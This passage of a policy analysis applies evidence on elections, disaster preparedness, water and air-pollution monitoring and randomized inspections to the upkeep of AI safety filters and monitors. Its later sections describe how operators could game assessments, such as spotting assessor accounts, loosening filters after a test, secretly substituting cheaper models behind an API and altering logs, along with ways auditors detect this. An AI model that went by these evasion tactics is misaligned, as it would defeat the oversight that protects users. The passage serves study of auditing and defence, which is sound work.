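Suppose that effort costs (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2, so the marginal cost of each effort equals the effort itself. Let *RD*/(2*c*₀) be 10, and let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be 1. Errors in the hidden good's outcome are typically three times as large as in the visible good's, so their variance is 9 and *h*₂ is 1/9. The three precisions add up to 19/9. Effort on the visible good is then 10 ÷ (19/9), or about 4.74, and effort on the hidden good is a ninth of that.

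| Situation | Visible good | Hidden good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.74 | 0.53 | 4.21 |
| An election becomes twice as likely | 9.47 | 1.05 | 8.42 |
| Publication raises *h*₂ to 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Both changes | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |

Doubling the chance of an election makes the government work harder on both goods, but most of the extra effort goes to the visible one, and the gap in effort between them doubles. Publishing reliable information about the hidden good closes this gap. It also raises total effort from 5.26 to 6.67, because voters can judge the government's competence better. But the government puts less effort into the visible good, so people who depend on it may object.

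Stronger pressure may not help the hidden good at all if both goods need the same staff. Suppose each unit of effort on one good adds 0.2 to the marginal cost of the other. The hidden good then gets no effort, even when the chance of an election doubles. With publication, each good gets 2.78 units. If a city's few engineers can either speed up an assistant or test its filters, a closer mayoral race might not lead to any more filter testing.

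Voters' expectations can also keep effort on a hidden good low. In a second version of Mani and Mukand's model, a competent government gets more out of each unit of effort on that good. If voters expect no effort, they attribute a good outcome to luck, so the government gets little credit and makes no effort. If they expect a lot, they credit the government for good results, which makes effort worthwhile. In this version, more democracy first widens the gap between the goods but narrows it beyond some intermediate level. A campaign that led voters to expect regular tests of public AI systems might therefore improve upkeep, although Mani and Mukand give no measured example of such a campaign working.

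Some cross-country evidence fits the theory. Mani and Mukand cite Gauri and Khaleghian's finding that democracies had lower immunisation coverage than autocracies. But countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak support. Studies of how people vote after floods and storms come closer to testing the mechanism.

### Whether voters undervalue prevention

Using U.S. data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

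The simplest explanation for why voters don't reward upkeep is that they are short-sighted. If so, publishing an agency's test results would do little to protect its upkeep budget, because voters would not reward good results whose benefits came later. Another possible explanation is that voters cannot tell whether the money was well spent.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) summarises a 2019 model in which Gailmard and Patty developed this idea. Voters in the model see what a politician spends on prevention, but they do not know how likely a disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians fund prevention even when it isn't needed, because they can profit from the spending, so voters have good reason to distrust it. A minister who awards a large AI monitoring contract could face the same suspicion, since few voters can judge whether the system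 needed it.

Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide a $100m budget between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, which suggests that people value prevention when they have to choose. They told a randomly selected group that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100bn to $7bn. On average, that group gave preparedness $5.25m more than the $44.4m given by people who were not told this. The increase is modest given the size of the claimed savings, but it is evidence that doubts about effectiveness are part of the problem.

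People who had lived through a disaster were no more likely to favour preparedness, whether researchers used respondents' own accounts or county records of injuries and damage. Patience was a better predictor, with the most patient third or so of respondents giving about $2m more to preparedness than the least patient. Since disaster experience did not predict support for preparedness, one public AI breach may not create lasting support for routine monitoring. Respondents also gave up nothing of their own by answering the survey, and did not have to weigh preparedness against a candidate's other policies.

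Hartmann's experiment was more like an election. In November 2018, 810 people in 36 flood-prone villages in southern Malawi each saw six pairs of hypothetical parliamentary candidates and chose one from each pair. Hartmann randomly varied what each candidate had done before and after a flood, and measured how each action changed the chance that a respondent would choose that candidate.

| What respondents learned about the candidate | Change in support |
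|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 percentage points |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 points |
| Preparedness plan limited the damage | +11 points |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 points |
| Visited the disaster site | +16 points |

Respondents gave less credit for effort on preparedness than for effort on relief, and the difference was statistically significant. But they valued preparedness that worked about as much as relief that reached the village. Hartmann concludes that voters want effective prevention but doubt that preparedness efforts will work. In an exploratory analysis, respondents who had seen more profiles in which preparedness worked gave more credit for preparedness efforts.

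A candidate's corruption record did not measurably change how respondents valued preparedness work, so corruption does not seem to explain the doubts in this experiment. This result doesn't refute Gailmard and Patty's model, though, because respondents knew whether each candidate had a conviction, while voters in the model have to guess.

The experiment also told respondents that a flood had happened and whether the plan had limited the damage, which is information voters rarely have. Hartmann did not register the hypothesis about effectiveness in advance, so the result needs repeating. For AI upkeep, the finding is a reason to publish evidence that the safeguards work, such as the share of new attacks they catch. Announcing that the agency has spent more on them would give voters evidence only of effort.

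### When voters reward road maintenance

Drivers can feel whether a road is maintained, so election results can help test whether voters respond to upkeep. Harding's *Attribution and Accountability* linked results from more than 3,000 polling stations in Ghana's 2004 and 2008 presidential elections to government measurements of nearby trunk roads. Inspectors scored each stretch of road from 0 to 100 for damage and bumpiness. Harding grouped the polling stations into 438 small areas and compared changes in road condition with changes in the governing party's vote. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between areas, such as their ethnic make-up.

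The governing party's vote share rose by 1.4 percentage points more in areas where roads within five kilometres improved by one standard deviation (about 29 points) than in areas without such an improvement. Allowing for separate trends in each district reduced the estimate to 0.6 points. Both effects are small, but the party's candidate won 49.13 percent in the first round in 2008, less than a point short of a majority, and lost the run-off.

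Ghana's central government decides on major road maintenance, so voters know whom to blame. Harding tested whether this matters using school data. The presidential vote was related to changes in pupil-teacher ratios and the number of primary schools, which the central government controls, but not to changes in textbooks, classrooms and toilets, for which local authorities and donors share responsibility. This fits the view that voters need to know who is responsible, although the school analysis uses larger areas and is less precise than the road analysis.

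Evidence from India challenges the visibility theory. Goyal (2024), in *Do Citizens Enforce Accountability for Public Goods Provision?*, studied 180,000 roads built under a national programme that covered half a million villages. The ruling party gained no votes from them. Population rules partly determined which villages received roads, so Goyal could also isolate roads whose locations were not chosen for political reasons. These brought no electoral gain either.

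A new road is a highly visible public good. Goyal also tested whether poor quality, low salience, short-sighted voters, corruption or confusion about who was responsible could explain the lack of electoral rewards, and found that none did. Visibility and clear responsibility may therefore be necessary for electoral rewards but not sufficient.

The difference from Ghana remains unexplained. It may arise because Harding measured the vote close to each road, while gains in a few Indian villages could disappear in constituency-wide totals. The Journal of Politics' summary of Goyal's research, *Accountability Deficits in Public Goods Provision*, reports that the programme connected on average 8 to 9 percent of the villages in a state constituency. The Indian study also concerns new roads, and people may react differently when a road they already use falls apart. An AI system's users might resent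 losing a service more than they appreciate gaining it, but they rarely lose anything they use when a filter decays.

### How elections change what officials maintain

Politicians may respond to elections even when they can't be sure voters will reward them. *The Persistent Impact of Electoral Incentives on the Quality of Infrastructure* (Rogger and Somani, 2023) examined all the water points built in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Tanzania between 1970 and 2014. Those installed shortly before an election were more likely to be working today than those installed shortly afterwards. Politicians seem to have chosen different providers before elections.

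The comparison suggests that electoral pressure can improve work that lasts for decades, but the improvement came from construction quality and faded after the election. AI filters need constant attention, so a burst of good work every four years would leave long periods of decay. The decaying filter described earlier was missing 30 percent of attacks after six months.

Elections can also change when and where maintenance happens without improving it overall. Bock and Blemings (2024), in *Road maintenance over the local election cycle*, analysed 5,978 road maintenance projects that Pittsburgh completed between 2009 and 2017. The timing of work changed in mayoral election years, and the city shifted projects between wards according to the political make-up of their registered voters. They estimate that each mayoral election added $90,623 in road-related costs. Areas that received more maintenance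 just before an election also had more major injuries from crashes.

This happened in a city that has had no Republican mayor since 1960, so elections can affect maintenance even when seats are not closely contested. According to the paper, the effects might be larger in cities with more competition. With an AI system, an elected official could bring forward tests likely to produce good news and put off until after the vote any repair that would interrupt service. A fixed testing schedule would make both harder.

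California's drinking water is the closest comparison to AI upkeep because much of the danger is invisible. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure* (Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang, 2026) followed 273 cities and 551 special districts that supplied water between 2003 and 2022. Voters choose the officials who run these utilities, but many seats go uncontested. Every council election in Santa Fe Springs was contested, with an average winning margin of 1.8 percent. The Ponderosa Community Services District held only two board elections in the same period, with an average margin above 45 percent.

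Places with more contested elections had cleaner water, even after the researchers allowed for income, water sources and other local conditions. This could still reflect an unmeasured difference between communities, so they also studied 115 local governments that moved their elections to coincide with federal ones. Such a move raises turnout. In the researchers' data, turnout for council elections was 27 percent when they coincided with federal or state elections and 16 percent otherwise.

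After the change, pollution fell by about half a standard deviation on average, an estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The fall was also surprisingly large, at 0.064 on the researchers' index, when the average score across all the utilities was only 0.030. A fall that large is possible only if the governments that switched had much dirtier water than average, or would have had it without the change. The study is therefore better evidence that electoral competition helps than of the size of the effect.

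Bodéré and colleagues also found that governments with more frequent elections responded more strongly when outside funding became available. But the two groups' estimates, 0.48 and 0.33, are imprecise, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

To judge whether utilities invest too little, the researchers compared the cost of improvements with what residents would pay for cleaner water, which they inferred from house prices on either side of utility boundaries. They estimate that more investment would be worthwhile for about 39 percent of the governments, which serve 64 percent of Californians. In a simulation where every government faced consistently contested elections, investment in the most polluted fifth rose by more than 25 percent, and households there gained an average of $20 a year. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that voters respond to changes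 in their own welfare.

Water utilities must also disclose problems that residents could not detect themselves. Federal law requires them to notify the public within 24 hours of a violation that poses an acute health risk, and within 30 days of other breaches of contaminant limits. No comparable group of Californian utilities operated without these rules, so the study cannot separate the effects of disclosure and competition. In Mani and Mukand's model, the two reinforce each other.

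### When the staff cannot deliver

Even perfect information may not help voters if public employees can't do the work. *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability* (Slough, 2024) models a politician who divides a budget between a public good and private gain. A competent politician is better at getting public employees to work, and voters judge the politician's competence by what those employees produce.

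In the model, funding the public good yields *q* units if the staff succeed and nothing if they fail. The quality of the bureaucracy determines *q*. The staff's chance of success is θ, which also measures how closely the politician supervises them. The politician values a unit of the public good as much as a unit of private gain. In a final term, with no election ahead, the politician funds the public good only if *q* × θ is greater than 1.

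Suppose θ is 0.8 for a competent politician and 0.4 for an incompetent one.

| Quality of the bureaucracy (*q*) | Competent: *q* × θ | Incompetent: *q* × θ | Who funds the public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | Neither |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Only the competent politician |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Both |

The prospect of re-election changes the thresholds in the first term, but the pattern is similar. With a weak bureaucracy, both competent and incompetent politicians take the money, so voters learn nothing about competence from the lack of a public good. If the bureaucracy is moderately good, only competent politicians provide the public good, so seeing it helps voters re-elect them.

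With a strong bureaucracy, competent and incompetent politicians both fund it, so voters learn little about competence from news that a politician spent the budget honestly. They can still learn from the results, because competent politicians succeed more often. This may explain why experiments that give voters information about politicians have such mixed findings. Some inform voters about spending and others about results, and the quality of public administration varies widely across the places studied.

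Slough tested the theory by re-examining existing studies of Brazilian mayors. In towns with relatively weak bureaucracies, some mayors behaved well in their first term but took more for themselves in their second, when they could not run again. In towns with stronger bureaucracies, mayors' behavior did not worsen in this way, and voters did not change their opinion of a mayor when they learned that the mayor was honest. The pattern fits the theory, but Slough designed both the theory and the method for combining the studies, and towns with stronger bureaucracies may differ in other ways.

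Publishing an AI filter's poor catch rate may not lead to improvement if the agency responsible can't hire anyone who knows how to retrain it. A politician would gain little by giving such an agency more money, and voters would see the same poor result whoever was in charge. Similarly, in the Bodéré study, Californian governments with fewer highly paid, skilled employees found it harder to carry out water investments.

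### Which AI upkeep elections can protect

Elections can protect upkeep if voters learn how well a system is maintained before they vote, believe that upkeep prevents harm, and know which elected official is responsible. That official must have staff who can do the work, and must face a rival who could win. The people at risk must also be able to vote in that election. Two hypothetical public bodies illustrate how far these conditions might hold: a national regulator with a unit that monitors private AI systems, and a state benefits agency that uses an AI system to answer claimants and flag suspicious claims. The evidence from roads, water and floods applies to them only by analogy.

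| Condition | Regulator's monitoring unit | Benefits agency's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Voters learn how good the upkeep is | Rarely, except after a public failure | In part, since claimants notice stopped payments |
| They know which official is responsible | Hard, because operators and other agencies also affect the outcome | Easier, if the governor controls the agency |
| They believe upkeep prevents harm | Doubtful without published results | More likely if errors fall after repairs |
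| Staff can do the work | Depends on hiring people who can test advanced models | Depends on staff and on access to the supplier's system |
| People at risk can vote | Only those who live in the country | Most claimants, but few people elsewhere |

### A regulator's AI monitoring unit

Voters can hold the monitoring unit accountable only through the politicians who appoint its leaders and set its budget, except in the US states where they elect an attorney general who also enforces rules on AI. A politician may get more credit for AI safety by visiting a hacked hospital than by paying for routine tests. In Hartmann's experiment, visiting the disaster site won more support than any other action, including preparedness that worked.

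The number of AI incidents in a year would be a poor measure of the unit's performance, even if the count were complete, because it also depends on the skill of attackers, the release of new models, the operators' own upkeep and many other factors. Mani and Mukand count this as a form of low visibility, because voters can observe the outcome but cannot tell how much the government contributed to it. If chance gives the incident count an error variance of 1 and eight outside influences each add another 1, the total is 9 and the precision is 1/9, the same as for the hidden good in the earlier example.

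Counting incidents more carefully would not remove those eight influences. The unit could instead publish measures of things it controls, such as the share of planned tests it completed on time and the number of faults planted by outsiders that it found. The unit could do well on the first measure alone by running quick, easy tests, but the second gives voters some evidence of quality. If the two measures together raised the precision to 1, monitoring effort in the model would rise from 0.53 to 3.33.

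Few voters would read such figures, so most would depend on journalists, opposition politicians and campaign groups to notice a missed target and explain why it matters. The figures would also change few votes if nobody believed that monitoring prevents harm. The regulator could address this by publishing cases where a test found a fault, the operator repaired it and a second test confirmed the repair.

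### A benefits agency's AI system

The benefits agency has a better chance of hearing from voters, because it deals with them directly. Claimants notice when a payment stops, and many will complain. But they may not know that the AI system flagged their claim, or that an update last month made it flag more honest claims. The agency's processing times are easier to see, so an official under electoral pressure might have engineers make the system faster instead of more accurate.

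Claimants may have influence even if they are a minority of voters. Mani and Mukand also consider two groups of voters who care about different goods. The smaller group can attract more resources than the larger one if it can judge the good it cares about much more clearly. Claimants who receive regular figures on wrongly stopped payments might therefore matter to the governor out of proportion to their numbers.

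Information may work better when people also have help in using it. Bedi and Kuld (2026) studied a programme that entitles rural households to paid work in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, India. They found no immediate effect from a public information campaign alone. When the campaign was combined with a grievance system supported by a nongovernmental organisation, households worked more than ten extra days a year in the programme. The study can't rule out a delayed effect of the campaign, and it did not measure votes. Still, it suggests that the benefits agency should not only publish its error rate but also give claimants a way to challenge decisions.

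Voters also need to know who is responsible. If the governor's office sets the testing schedule and pays for repairs, voters can blame the governor when tests are late. If local offices run the system, the federal government funds it and a private supplier updates the filters, each can blame the others. Harding's results for Ghanaian textbooks suggest that votes may then have little connection to upkeep. The agency could name one senior official to answer for the whole system, even though several organisations maintain its parts.

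Elections give the agency a stronger reason to prevent wrongful refusals than to protect people outside the state. If the system can run code and its safeguards decay, an attacker might use it to break into computers in another country. The victims can't vote in the governor's election, and the state's own voters may never learn of the attack. Preventing it would also mean higher taxes or slower service for those voters, so even if they were well informed, they might choose to spend too little on that safeguard.

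## Measuring upkeep from outside and setting inspections

Voters, customers and insurers can reward upkeep only if they have trustworthy figures on the technical state of an operator's safety layers. Several measures exist, but a badly maintained service can look good on any one of them.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of recorded incidents is the easiest figure to understand, but it rises when monitoring improves. Suppose people seriously misuse a chatbot 40 times in one quarter, and a neglected monitor detects 10 cases. The operator repairs the monitor, and in the next quarter it detects 18 of 24 cases. The recorded count has risen by 80 percent even though misuse has fallen by 40 percent.

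Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a congressional subcommittee that very large American factories began reporting more than double their previous injury rates in the late 1980s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had just fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

Counts of AI incidents are just as hard to interpret. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law sets a high threshold for mandatory reports. The totals can't show how much of the increase came from better reporting.

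Records of who found each incident first can be used to estimate the share of incidents a monitor catches. If outsiders report ten incidents and the monitor had already flagged six of them, it probably catches about 60 percent of such incidents. The estimate will be wrong if the incidents outsiders notice are unusually easy or hard for the monitor to detect.

### Other signals and a sample report

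An outsider can ask for five other kinds of figures:

- Catch rates on fresh test attacks come closest to measuring whether a filter works. But they depend on who wrote the attacks, and a filter can reach 100 percent by blocking everything, so the operator should also report how many harmless requests it blocked.
- Monitoring coverage is the share of activity that a monitor checks. A monitor that no longer recognises attacks can still cover 99 percent of sessions, and the other 1 percent may involve the most dangerous tools.
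- The time from an alert to a human response shows whether anyone is on duty. An operator can shorten it by raising the monitor's threshold so that fewer alerts arrive, or by letting staff mark alerts as seen before investigating them.
- Overdue repairs are faults that the operator knows about and has not fixed by its own deadline. A team that stops testing finds no new faults and may soon have none overdue.
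- Staffing and spending measure effort. They can rise because the service has more users, or fall because engineers have automated a task. A vacancy can still be an early warning, since a layer takes time to decay after its engineer leaves.

An operator should publish these figures together because each has a different weakness. A one-page report for the general-purpose chatbot might look like this (the numbers are invented).

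| Upkeep report | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| New test attacks that the filters caught | 372 of 400 (93%) | 356 of 400 (89%) |
| Harmless test requests that the filters blocked | 11 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |
| Tool-using sessions that the monitor checked | 99% | 97% |
| Hours when the monitor was down | 6 | 31 |
| Median time from a planted alert to a person's response | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
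| Slowest response to 30 planted alerts | 41 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Banned test users who got back in | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Repairs past their deadline | 2 (oldest: 31 days late) | 5 (oldest: 74 days late) |
| Upkeep posts filled | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Spending on upkeep | $1.5m | $1.4m |
| Serious incidents that the monitor found first | 9 | 11 |
| Serious incidents that outsiders found first | 2 | 7 |
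| Major changes | None | New model on 4 August; filters retested that day |

The catch rate fell by four percentage points, about the smallest drop that tests of this size can distinguish from chance. Missed attacks rose by more than half, from 28 to 44. Spending barely changed, but three people left, repairs fell behind and one alert waited more than three hours.

The monitor is probably missing more incidents than before. Recorded incidents rose from 11 to 18, and the share that outsiders found first rose from 18 to 39 percent. Better detection might explain the higher count if the outsiders' share had not risen too.

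The report should also state who wrote the attacks, when they wrote them and which customers the figures leave out. An attacker could use some of this information, especially the hours when the monitor was down. The operator could give assessors the full report immediately and publish the sensitive details after making the repairs.

### Automatic pollution monitors in China

China's central government used to rely on cities to report their own air pollution. Low readings could help local officials win promotion, and nobody validated the data. An official could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent it readings in real time, with deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014 for cities that already had stations.

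In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) collected the exact date of the change in 123 cities with 654 stations. They compared reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide) just before and after that date. Nothing about the change would make actual pollution jump that day, so a jump in reported levels would point to earlier misreporting.

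Reported PM10 rose immediately after automation by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the post-automation average, and it stayed higher. The stations used the same PM10 equipment as before, and satellite measurements showed no jump. A city might have hidden its earlier misreporting by automating while pollution was falling seasonally, so the researchers also analysed the cities that waited until their deadline.

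The misreporting was widespread. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), city-level estimates showed an increase in reported pollution in more than 70 percent of cities, statistically significant in 33. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with more actual pollution.

The new system also made it harder to leave out bad readings. A station needed at least 20 hours of data to report a daily average, up from 12, and 324 days to report an annual average, up from 60. Large differences between neighbouring stations triggered an alert. Similar rules for AI operators could count a month without test results as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.

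But officials manipulated the automatic monitors too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how people sprayed water near sensors and how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government transferred the stations to six outside firms. The chance that a city had awarded a separate contract to the firm running its monitors then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent.

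After cities signed these contracts, their reported pollution fell, but satellite readings did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in those cities. Regulators also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. An instrument that resists tampering by one party can therefore still fail if that party colludes with the people who run it.

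### Mailed reports on drinking water

The Chinese study of automation shows that better monitoring made the figures more accurate, but it doesn't show that the air became cleaner. American drinking water provides evidence on whether publication improves performance. A 1996 law required community water suppliers, starting in 1998, to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards.

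Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail water-quality reports directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) extended the research to the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, using data from 1990 to 2001. The law required suppliers with at least 10,000 customers to mail a report, those with 501 to 9,999 to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 500 or fewer only to provide it on request. The researchers matched suppliers that faced different requirements but had similar characteristics and earlier violations, then compared how their violation records changed.

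Disclosure reduced health-based violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted at least four years. Mailing may have had some additional effect, but this result was less consistent across the researchers' models.

Market pressure probably doesn't explain the improvement. Nearly all the suppliers were local monopolies, and drinking water made up a tiny fraction of their sales, so they lost little revenue when a customer switched to bottled water. Political pressure is also a less likely explanation, because the response did not vary with customers' demographics or political affiliation. Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely learned from measuring and reporting their performance, then improved their processes, but the researchers had no data to test this.

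If they are right, an AI operator might improve its upkeep once it starts publishing reports, even if few customers read them. That would matter most for a malware filter, since customers have little reason to leave when the filter becomes less effective.

But the violation records have weaknesses. Suppliers might have timed their samples to avoid finding a violation, and checking this would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76 percent of health-based violations to the federal database, but only about 16 percent of monitoring and reporting violations. Monitoring and reporting violations, which are the most like skipped AI tests, were therefore missing most often, and the researchers left them out of their main analysis.

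### What AI lacks

Outsiders have no agreed unit for comparing how well two operators maintain their AI safety systems. Air pollution can be compared across cities because a microgram per cubic metre means the same thing in each, but an AI catch rate depends on the attacks used to test the system. A rate of 89 percent on one operator's attacks may be a better result than 95 percent on another's easier ones. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI risk standards predate frontier systems.

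An assessor could send the same new attacks to several operators in the same week and compare how many each operator's filters caught on that set. This would not show whether filters had improved since last year unless someone could establish that this year's attacks were as difficult as last year's.

AI also lacks a tamper-resistant way to measure upkeep. People could distort the Chinese samplers' readings with cotton and water, but the samplers sent those readings directly to the central government. An AI operator keeps its logs on its own servers and can change what they record. Test attacks from outside accounts can serve as an independent check, much as satellites did for pollution. Such attacks can test a chatbot's filters, but they can't show whether anyone read an internal alert.

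### Tests that operators can see coming

An operator may pass an honestly run test by improving its safety layers just beforehand. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied a similar problem in the United States, where many monitors measured particle pollution only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a year ahead. Satellites passed over every day, so Zou could compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

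The air around these sites contained 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its recent air quality was good. There was no gap at sites that measured pollution every day, or at sites whose monitor had been retired. Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped coordinate the reductions.

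Local governments may also skip measurements. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether shutdowns at more than 1,300 monitors coincided with county pollution alerts, which governments base on their own forecasts. They found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. For AI, an assessor could check whether a monitor's outages tend to coincide with model launches or known waves of attacks.

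Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that detected when a diesel car was being tested and turned the full pollution controls on only then, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

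The official test could not expose Volkswagen's emissions problem, because the software was designed to recognise the test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions in 2014 about emissions in actual use. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, then warned manufacturers that EPA might add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably encounter, and reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request.

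An AI operator might recognise an assessor's account and apply a stricter filter to it, or put its best reviewers on duty during a scheduled test. Assessors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts, writing attacks in the style of real users and spreading them over several weeks among harmless requests. They need the operator's permission first, since its terms may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, but they do not have to reveal which accounts they will use.

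### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

Even a realistic test is useful only if the public gets the system the assessor tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this problem for models rented through an API. A provider may secretly replace the advertised model with another, often to cut running costs. The paper considers ways to avoid detection, including replacing the model for only some requests, evading benchmarks and limiting the information customers receive. It also considers quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computation.

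Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose the advertised model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and a cheaper model answers 60 percent. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, an auditor needs about 30 questions for an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the provider uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the expected score falls only to 78 percent, and the auditor needs about 2,500 questions for the same chance.

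More questions may not help if a lower score could also have an innocent explanation. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may run the advertised model with different settings from the auditor's. It therefore defines honest service as any output the model could produce under a set of legitimate settings. An auditor who checks against only one setup may mistake an ordinary engineering choice for substitution.

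The method in *API-TAIL* needs only the text of replies from the service, but the auditor must also have the advertised model's weights to run the model separately and calculate how likely it was to produce each word. This is practical when the weights are public, but outsiders can't use the method on a closed model unless the developer gives them access.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some services show to users to check whether a provider has substituted a different model. The paper notes that many other methods require internal data or a provider that honestly reports which model it used. Auditors who rely only on the style of the replies may also miss a substitution that the provider is trying to disguise.

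These methods cover the model, but a safety assessor also has to check the filters, permissions and monitors around it. An operator could keep the same weights and loosen a filter the day after a test. An assessor using outside accounts might detect a large change, but would need inside access to compare the live settings with those in the test. For now, outsiders can sometimes find evidence of substitution, but they can't generally confirm that the system they tested is the one everyone else uses.

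### Timing inspections and setting fines

In the earlier example, the operator gains $0.25m for each month it neglects its safety layers. Suppose an inspector visits every December. The operator can neglect the layers for 11 months, restore them in December and pass, gaining $2.75m a year. Raising the fine for failing an inspection makes no difference, because the operator passes every one.

Now suppose that an inspector has a 1-in-12 chance of visiting each month without warning. On average there is still one inspection a year, but every month of neglect carries a risk. If *s* is the monthly chance of an inspection, *F* is the fine and *g* is the monthly gain from neglect, the inspections deter neglect when

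*s* × *F* ≥ *g*

With *s* at 1/12 and *g* at $0.25m, the fine has to be at least $3m. An operator that neglects its layers until someone catches it would gain $3m on average ($0.25m a month for 12 months), and a $3m fine would cancel that gain.

The chance of an inspection must be the same every month, regardless of when the last one took place. If the regulator promises exactly one visit each calendar year, the operator can neglect upkeep after that visit until the year ends. If the visit is equally likely to fall in any month, the operator has an average of 5.5 months for neglect, worth nearly $1.4m.

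The $3m figure also depends on several assumptions:

- The operator cares only about its expected gains and losses, and can afford the fine.
- It gets no warning of the visit.
- Neglect gains it the same amount every month, and one month of upkeep fully restores the layers.
- The inspector always detects neglect, never mistakes good upkeep for neglect, and always imposes the fine.

If the inspector detects neglect only 60 percent of the time, the fine must rise to $5m. False findings push it higher. Let *d* be the chance that the inspector finds fault with a neglected system, and *f* the chance of a false finding against a well-kept one. The condition becomes

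*s* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*

With *d* at 60 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the fine has to be $6m. An operator that does everything right would still expect to pay $0.6m a year in mistaken fines. The regulator could require a second failed test before imposing a fine, but it would have to run that test before the operator could make repairs.

Detection also depends on how long the neglect has lasted. The neglected filter starts with a 95 percent catch rate and loses 5 percent of its remaining rate each month. An inspector sends it 100 attacks and fails it if it catches fewer than 90. About 1 percent of well-kept filters would fail this test by chance, which is low enough to ignore here.

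| Months of neglect | Catch rate | Chance of failing the test | Fine needed to deter that month of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 38% | $7.8m |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | $3.5m |
| 3 | 81% | 98% | $3.0m |

A $3m fine therefore deters long neglect but not short lapses. An operator that skipped upkeep every other month would gain $0.25m each time and expect to pay less than $0.1m in fines. Short lapses do less harm, but they could become routine.

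A larger test would solve much of this problem. With 400 attacks and a pass mark of 371, about 95 percent of filters neglected for one month would fail, compared with about 2 percent of well-kept filters. The chatbot in the sample report would have narrowly passed in the spring, with 372, and failed in the summer, with 356. Adding 300 test attacks may well be cheaper than trying to collect a fine that is more than twice as large.

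More frequent inspections also reduce the fine needed. If the monthly chance of inspection is 1 in 4 and inspectors always detect neglect, a $1m fine is enough. A start-up with $2m can't pay a $3m fine, so its monthly chance of inspection would have to be at least 1 in 8, or about 1 in 5 if inspectors detect neglect only 60 percent of the time.

Frequent checks may cost less than they seem to. In figures Zou cites, a particle-pollution monitor cost roughly $21,000 a year to run every sixth day and $41,000 to run daily, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. The cost of automated test attacks may also rise more slowly than their frequency, since most of the work is in writing good attacks and arranging access. Interviews and examinations of internal systems require additional staff time on every visit.

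Reliable dated records would make even announced inspections more useful. If December's inspector could use them to prove that the operator had neglected its filter since January, a fine based on the length of the neglect could take away the whole $2.75m gain. The operator would then have a reason to falsify the records, so the regulator would need a separate, larger penalty for tampering.

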